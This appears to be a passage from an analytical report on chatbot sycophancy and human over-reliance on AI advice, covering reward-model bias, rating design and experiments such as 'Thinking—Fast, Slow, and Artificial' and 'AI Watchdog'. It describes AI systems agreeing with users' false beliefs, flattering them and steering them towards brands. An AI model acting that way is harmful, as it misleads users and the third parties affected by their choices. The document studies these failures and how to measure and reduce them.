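Whether gentle training increases or reduces agreement depends on the agreeing answer's average log-odds across pairs that set it against a correcting one, not just on how often it wins. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 55% of the votes in nine such pairs and 5% in a tenth, where it is absurd. Its log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative. Gentle training would therefore reduce agreement, even though the agreeing answer won nine of the ten pairs. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can instead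 increase agreement.

To test whether publicly available reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, this selection produced more sycophantic answers on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and fewer on the rest.

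This confirms that scores drive behaviour in the way the theory predicts, but the experiments began with finished reward models, so they don't show whether human bias produced the scores. A reward model that can't identify the right answer might score a confident mistake highly even if the people who labelled its data were scrupulous. Corrections also scored higher on most questions.

*Who's in Charge?* tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favors disempowering answers. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw such answers, and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 candidate answers to each. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The reward model did not show the strong preference for them that raw user ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

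Sycophancy may also depend on who labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will make models more sycophantic when users judge the answers to their own questions, because they share the mistake that the agreeable answer repeats. A paid annotator may recognise the mistake. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are riskier training data than annotators' picks, since nearly all clicks come from the person who asked. Nobody has tested this directly, and annotators might still favour the answer that seems kinder to the user.

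Companies often check labels by asking whether annotators agree with one another, but that won't reveal a preference that most annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases from shared working conditions, and it applies equally to a shared preference for answers that agree with the annotator. If ten annotators all prefer the flattering answer, their labels will match and appear reliable.

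Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop the amplification, a penalty for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.58, exactly the advantage that agreement had gained. The chatbot would still agree 30% of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, a company needs to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false, which is easier for questions about timing belts than for questions about quarrels.

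### When a liking deserves deference

Some would argue that if people like sycophantic answers and keep liking them, a company has no business overruling them. Adults choose friends who take their side, newspapers that share their politics and doctors with a comforting manner. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and the people who picked the sycophantic AI after trying two alternatives seem to have known what they were picking. Researchers' standards can also be challenged, since a vote on Reddit reflects the norms of Reddit users. Sharma and colleagues, who worry about disempowerment more than most, accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself and that users' high ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They add that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower the user, even when the intentions behind it are good.

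The reply is that we should defer to what people want, and a misinformed rating may not express it. The car buyer wanted to know about her engine. If she liked the answer because she believed it was true, respecting her wishes means correcting it. In the same way, respecting the shoppers in Liang's experiment would have meant telling them that no television in the shop had 8K resolution. Similarly, when people describe a flattering AI as objective, their approval depends on believing that they are getting an outside view.

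Both sides can accept that it matters whether a user still likes an answer once she knows the facts. They disagree mainly about a user who knows that the chatbot flatters her and wants it to, even though it does her no good. The case for deferring to her seems strong as long as she is the only one harmed. It is weaker when she asks about a quarrel with her sister, because the sister who never gets an apology had no say in the rating.

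Respect for one user's choice is a reason to let her ask for a supportive chatbot, but not to train everyone's chatbot on her endorsement, since other users didn't make that choice. OpenAI moved partway towards this distinction after withdrawing the update, when it wrote that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities. A choice of tone is easy to defend as respect for what users choose, but a setting that changed the facts the chatbot gave about the timing belt would not be, unless the user had asked for fiction.

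### Scoring the behaviour and recording the rating

A measure of sycophancy should therefore not depend on whether users liked the answer. It should compare what the chatbot does when a user reveals a belief with what it does when she doesn't. For questions with a known answer, a simple version is

sycophancy = P(wrong answer when the user suggests it) − P(same wrong answer when she suggests nothing)

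Suppose a chatbot gives a particular wrong answer to 8% of questions when asked neutrally, and to 31% of the same questions when the user suggests that answer. Its sycophancy score is the difference, 23 percentage points. Subtracting the 8% excludes mistakes the chatbot would have made without the suggestion.

The test also needs questions on which the user is right, because a chatbot that contradicted everybody would score well on the formula but be useless. A researcher should check that correct suggestions don't make the chatbot's answers worse. The added sentence should give the user's opinion ("I'm fairly sure the belt is due") without evidence ("the mechanic showed me the cracks in it"), since evidence gives the chatbot a good reason to change its answer.

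When there is no correct answer to compare with, researchers can test for sycophancy by presenting the same case from opposite sides. If two flatmates each describe the same argument and the chatbot tells both of them that they were in the right, it can't have judged the argument on its merits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses 30 tasks, each with two opening messages that lean in opposite directions. A second AI model rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 9 for flattery and for agreement, and ratings above 5 count as a sign of sycophancy. High agreement ratings for both messages are stronger evidence than a high rating for one, which might just mean that the user had a point.

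These scores have their own weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues measured how often eleven models explicitly endorsed what a user had done, as a share of the replies that either endorsed or rejected it. A typical model gave only about 885 such replies to 3,027 general advice questions, so the main figure left out more than two-thirds of the answers. They report the same pattern under other ways of counting. But a chatbot can also be sycophantic by helping with a bad plan without commenting on it, and their human annotators could not reliably tell such tacit endorsement from neutrality. AI judges also readily change their verdicts under pressure, so a model used as the judge should not see the user's rating or the company's preference.

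The company should have users rate each answer twice, once when they read it and again later, and record the two ratings separately. To find out how much of the approval depends on missing information, it can vary what users learn before the second rating. Suppose 80% of users give a thumbs-up to a flattering but wrong answer. A week later, the company asks half of these users to rate it again, and 76% approve. It shows the other half the correct answer before asking them, and 45% approve. About 31 points of the approval therefore depended on not knowing the correct answer, and the week's delay accounts for about four.

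The 45% who still approve are the most likely to have wanted agreement, although some may have ignored the correction or wanted to appear consistent. Showing users the correct answer is better than telling them that the chatbot was flattering them, which strongly hints that they should lower their rating. If the user asked about a quarrel, the company could show them an answer based on a neutral account of the same events.

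Combining the score and the ratings into a single number would hide the cases that matter most. The average may look like an improvement when an update raises both sycophancy and immediate ratings, as the April update probably did. If an update lowers both, as the objective chatbot might, the company can check later ratings to see whether users came to appreciate the honesty, and test whether a more respectful correction would have bothered them less.

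## Over-reliance: accepting an answer and feeling sure of it

Chatbots can also mislead people without flattering them. Suppose the car buyer asks about the timing belt without giving an opinion. The chatbot says the belt is due for replacement, but her engine has a chain instead. She writes in the comment box, "I checked it and agreed." She may have looked up her engine in the manual, reread the answer and found that it made sense, or asked the chatbot whether it was sure. She could honestly call any of these checking, but only looking in the manual was likely to reveal the mistake.

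### Two acceptance rates

Researchers who study reliance mostly look at what people do with an answer, not what they say they did. They measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. They need both measures because someone who accepts every answer would score perfectly on the first.

Together, the two rates determine how much an acceptance reveals about the answer. If a chatbot is right with probability p, and people accept right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

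pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the chatbot is right half the time. If people accept 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 90% chance of being right. If they instead accept 80% of its wrong answers, the chance is only 53%, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### How far the advice moved someone

People sometimes accept an answer that they would have given anyway. To separate these cases from real influence, researchers ask for an answer before the advice as well as after it. With numbers, they can then calculate how far the person moved:

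weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the car buyer guesses that replacing the belt costs €400. The chatbot's estimate is €700, and she settles on €600. The weight is (600 − 400)/(700 − 400), or 0.67, because she moved two-thirds of the way to the chatbot's estimate. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

The final figure of €600 doesn't show this on its own. A buyer who first expected €600 would have a weight of 0, and one who first expected €100 would have a weight of 0.83. The formula is undefined for someone whose first guess matched the advice, which is reasonable because she had no chance to show whether she would follow it. When a question has only two possible answers, the equivalent measure is the share of people who switch to the chatbot's answer among those who first gave the other one.

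### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

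Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot had given equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about 54% of the answers they followed would have been right.

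People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of the others. Chatbot users were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without one. Chatbot users who happened to get more puzzles for which the chatbot had the wrong answer were not significantly less confident than the rest.

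The 79.8% figure comes only from the first experiment, and only from puzzles for which people opened the chat. Press reports have made it look broader. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, for example, gives it alongside the total of 1,372 participants. Across all the experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. In the first experiment, when the chatbot had a wrong answer to give, people followed it about 42% of the time if the puzzles for which they never opened the chat are included.

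"Surrender" also seems too strong a word for some of these cases. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of themselves, and 54% of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong. If someone thinks of ten cents, asks the chatbot and reads "ten cents", the chatbot has only confirmed their mistake. When people consulted a wrong chatbot, they solved at most 20% of the puzzles. If they would otherwise have solved 46%, like the group without a chatbot, the advice caused at least 26 wrong answers in every 100, and another 54 would have been wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before people opened the chat, so we can't tell which wrong answers the advice caused.

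People check more when they have a reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. An answer they accepted would have been right about 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the control group. The money and the feedback came together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

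### When people could say "I don't know"

Chatbot advice can also stop people from admitting they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. All participants could decline to answer, and some could consult the AI first. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* credits what appears to be the same research to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, but the three researchers work in Paris, Rome and Milan.

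In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with access to it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Even when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they had a better than even chance of being right. Those with AI were right 17% of the time, but their average confidence was 73.5, so most probably thought answering was a good bet. When the researchers repeated the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without it declined 41% of the time.

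Users might therefore rarely click an "I can't tell" button on a feedback form, even when it applies, because they see the button only after a fluent answer is on the screen.

### Finding out that an assistant is always wrong

Real users talk to the same chatbot many times, so they might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much the AI still influenced participants.

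When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no reliable difference. People mostly trusted the AI from the start and lost trust only when they saw that it was wrong.

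A programmer gets such feedback within seconds when her code doesn't run, but the car buyer may never get it. She could sincerely say that the chatbot has never given her a bad answer.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Users often say they accepted an answer because it was well explained. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a prepared reply from an invented AI called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. Each reply included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

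| Theta's reply included | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But in every row, an answer that people agreed with had only a 46% to 52% chance of being right.

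The choice of questions partly explains this. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible, and more than half of the participants would probably have given it without any advice. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 78% of participants agreed with it, so Theta can account for only about 28 of those percentage points.

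People also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. For replies with an explanation but no sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A company that asked its users this question would have concluded that the right and wrong replies were equally good.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory replies, even though the evidence against the answer was in the same paragraph, and with 83% of the consistent ones. Because only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, something else about those questions may explain the difference.

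Links to sources made people more confident, even though 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, which could explain some of the difference.

In a smaller study before this experiment, Kim and her co-workers watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, about the same as when they agreed with a right answer.

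Participants then revisited the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only eight. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Sources were more useful. One participant had accepted a calculation based on the wrong Go board size and discovered the mistake only after checking the sources.

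So if the car buyer asked the chatbot whether it was sure and it said yes, she might well feel that she had checked. Researchers have to observe users to find out what they did. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer questions with a chatbot while a browser extension recorded which websites they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on each answer. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not.

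### Whether people know that advice influenced them

People who accept a chatbot's answer without checking it may also not realise how much it influenced them. In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice was inconsistent, but it shifted people's judgements in whichever direction it pointed, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated its influence. Like the people who explained a choice they had never made, they may have believed that they were reporting their own reasons.

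In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with an AI that tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the AI was steering them towards. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages.

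Some participants may have noticed the manipulation without reporting it, as some people do with swapped photographs. But noticing may not help much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering them and still often chose the product it promoted. In their own experiment, a warning at the moment of manipulation reduced compliance to 53.7%, but people who received it reported no more awareness than those who received none. A company that only asked users whether they had felt influenced would have missed the warning's benefit.

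### When following is the sensible choice

Following a source that is usually right is often the best policy, even though the word "over-reliance" makes it sound like a failing. Suppose a chatbot answers about 90% of questions like the car buyer's correctly, and she would answer about 60% correctly on her own. If she accepts every answer, she accepts all of the wrong ones but is still right about 90% of the time.

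Half-hearted checking could make her less accurate. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and she corrects 60% of its mistakes but also rejects 10% of its right answers. She will then be right 87% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87). If the chatbot were right only 70% of the time, the same habits would make her right 81% of the time. Her checking improves her accuracy only when the chatbot is right less than about 86% of the time.

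Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a mistake would cost €800, a reliable check saves €40 on average, which is worth five minutes with the manual. Few people would spend five minutes checking an answer about a film.

Designs that increase over-reliance can still help users get more questions right. At the acceptance rates that Kim and her co-workers measured, people do better with sources alone than with explanations alone if the AI is right half the time. If it is right more than about three-quarters of the time, they do better with explanations alone. Real acceptance rates would probably change with the AI's accuracy, so the exact threshold isn't reliable.

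Whether people delegate sensibly depends on what they could have known about the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But they also found that leading models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so people used to those models had some reason to trust the advice. Reliance is harder to defend when people had clear evidence against the chatbot, as did those who received money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. They solved 64% of puzzles alone, while the chatbot was right about half the time. They still followed most of its wrong answers, and overall they did no better with it than without it.

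Even sensible trust makes endorsements uninformative. If someone accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the company can't learn from her thumbs-up whether a particular answer is right, because she would have given the wrong ones a thumbs-up too.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are meant to interrupt this kind of automatic acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the idea from medicine into research on AI advice. It tested three designs, which made people either decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company choosing by user ratings would probably have dropped those designs. People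 who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from the designs.

Later results have been mixed. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' review of earlier work, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewest when they saw the complete solution. Three other forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on how 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

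In the Watchdog experiment, some participants received a warning and had to write a response to it. They followed 63% of the steered recommendations, which was not significantly different from the 71.7% followed by participants without warnings or the 53.7% followed by those who received a warning but could carry on without responding. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Writing a response in the middle of a conversation may also distract people from the warning.

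Asking users to commit to an answer first can also make their agreement more informative. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the user is right 60% of the time on her own, and they make mistakes independently. If her first answer matches the chatbot's, the chance that the chatbot is right rises to 86%. If her answer differs, it falls to 73%. If she sees the chatbot's answer first and accepts it whatever it is, the chance stays at 80%.

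The extra information comes from her first answer, however, and her later thumbs-up may be no more reliable than it would have been without one. None of these experiments compared how well people's ratings tracked accuracy with and without a first answer. Committing to an answer first might also make people defend it against good advice. And many users ask a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer, so they couldn't give one first.

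If the car buyer had first written that she thought her engine had a chain, and then given a thumbs-up to the answer that the belt was due, the company would have known that the chatbot had changed her mind. It still wouldn't have known whether she had opened the manual, but it would have had a good reason to check the chatbot's answer.
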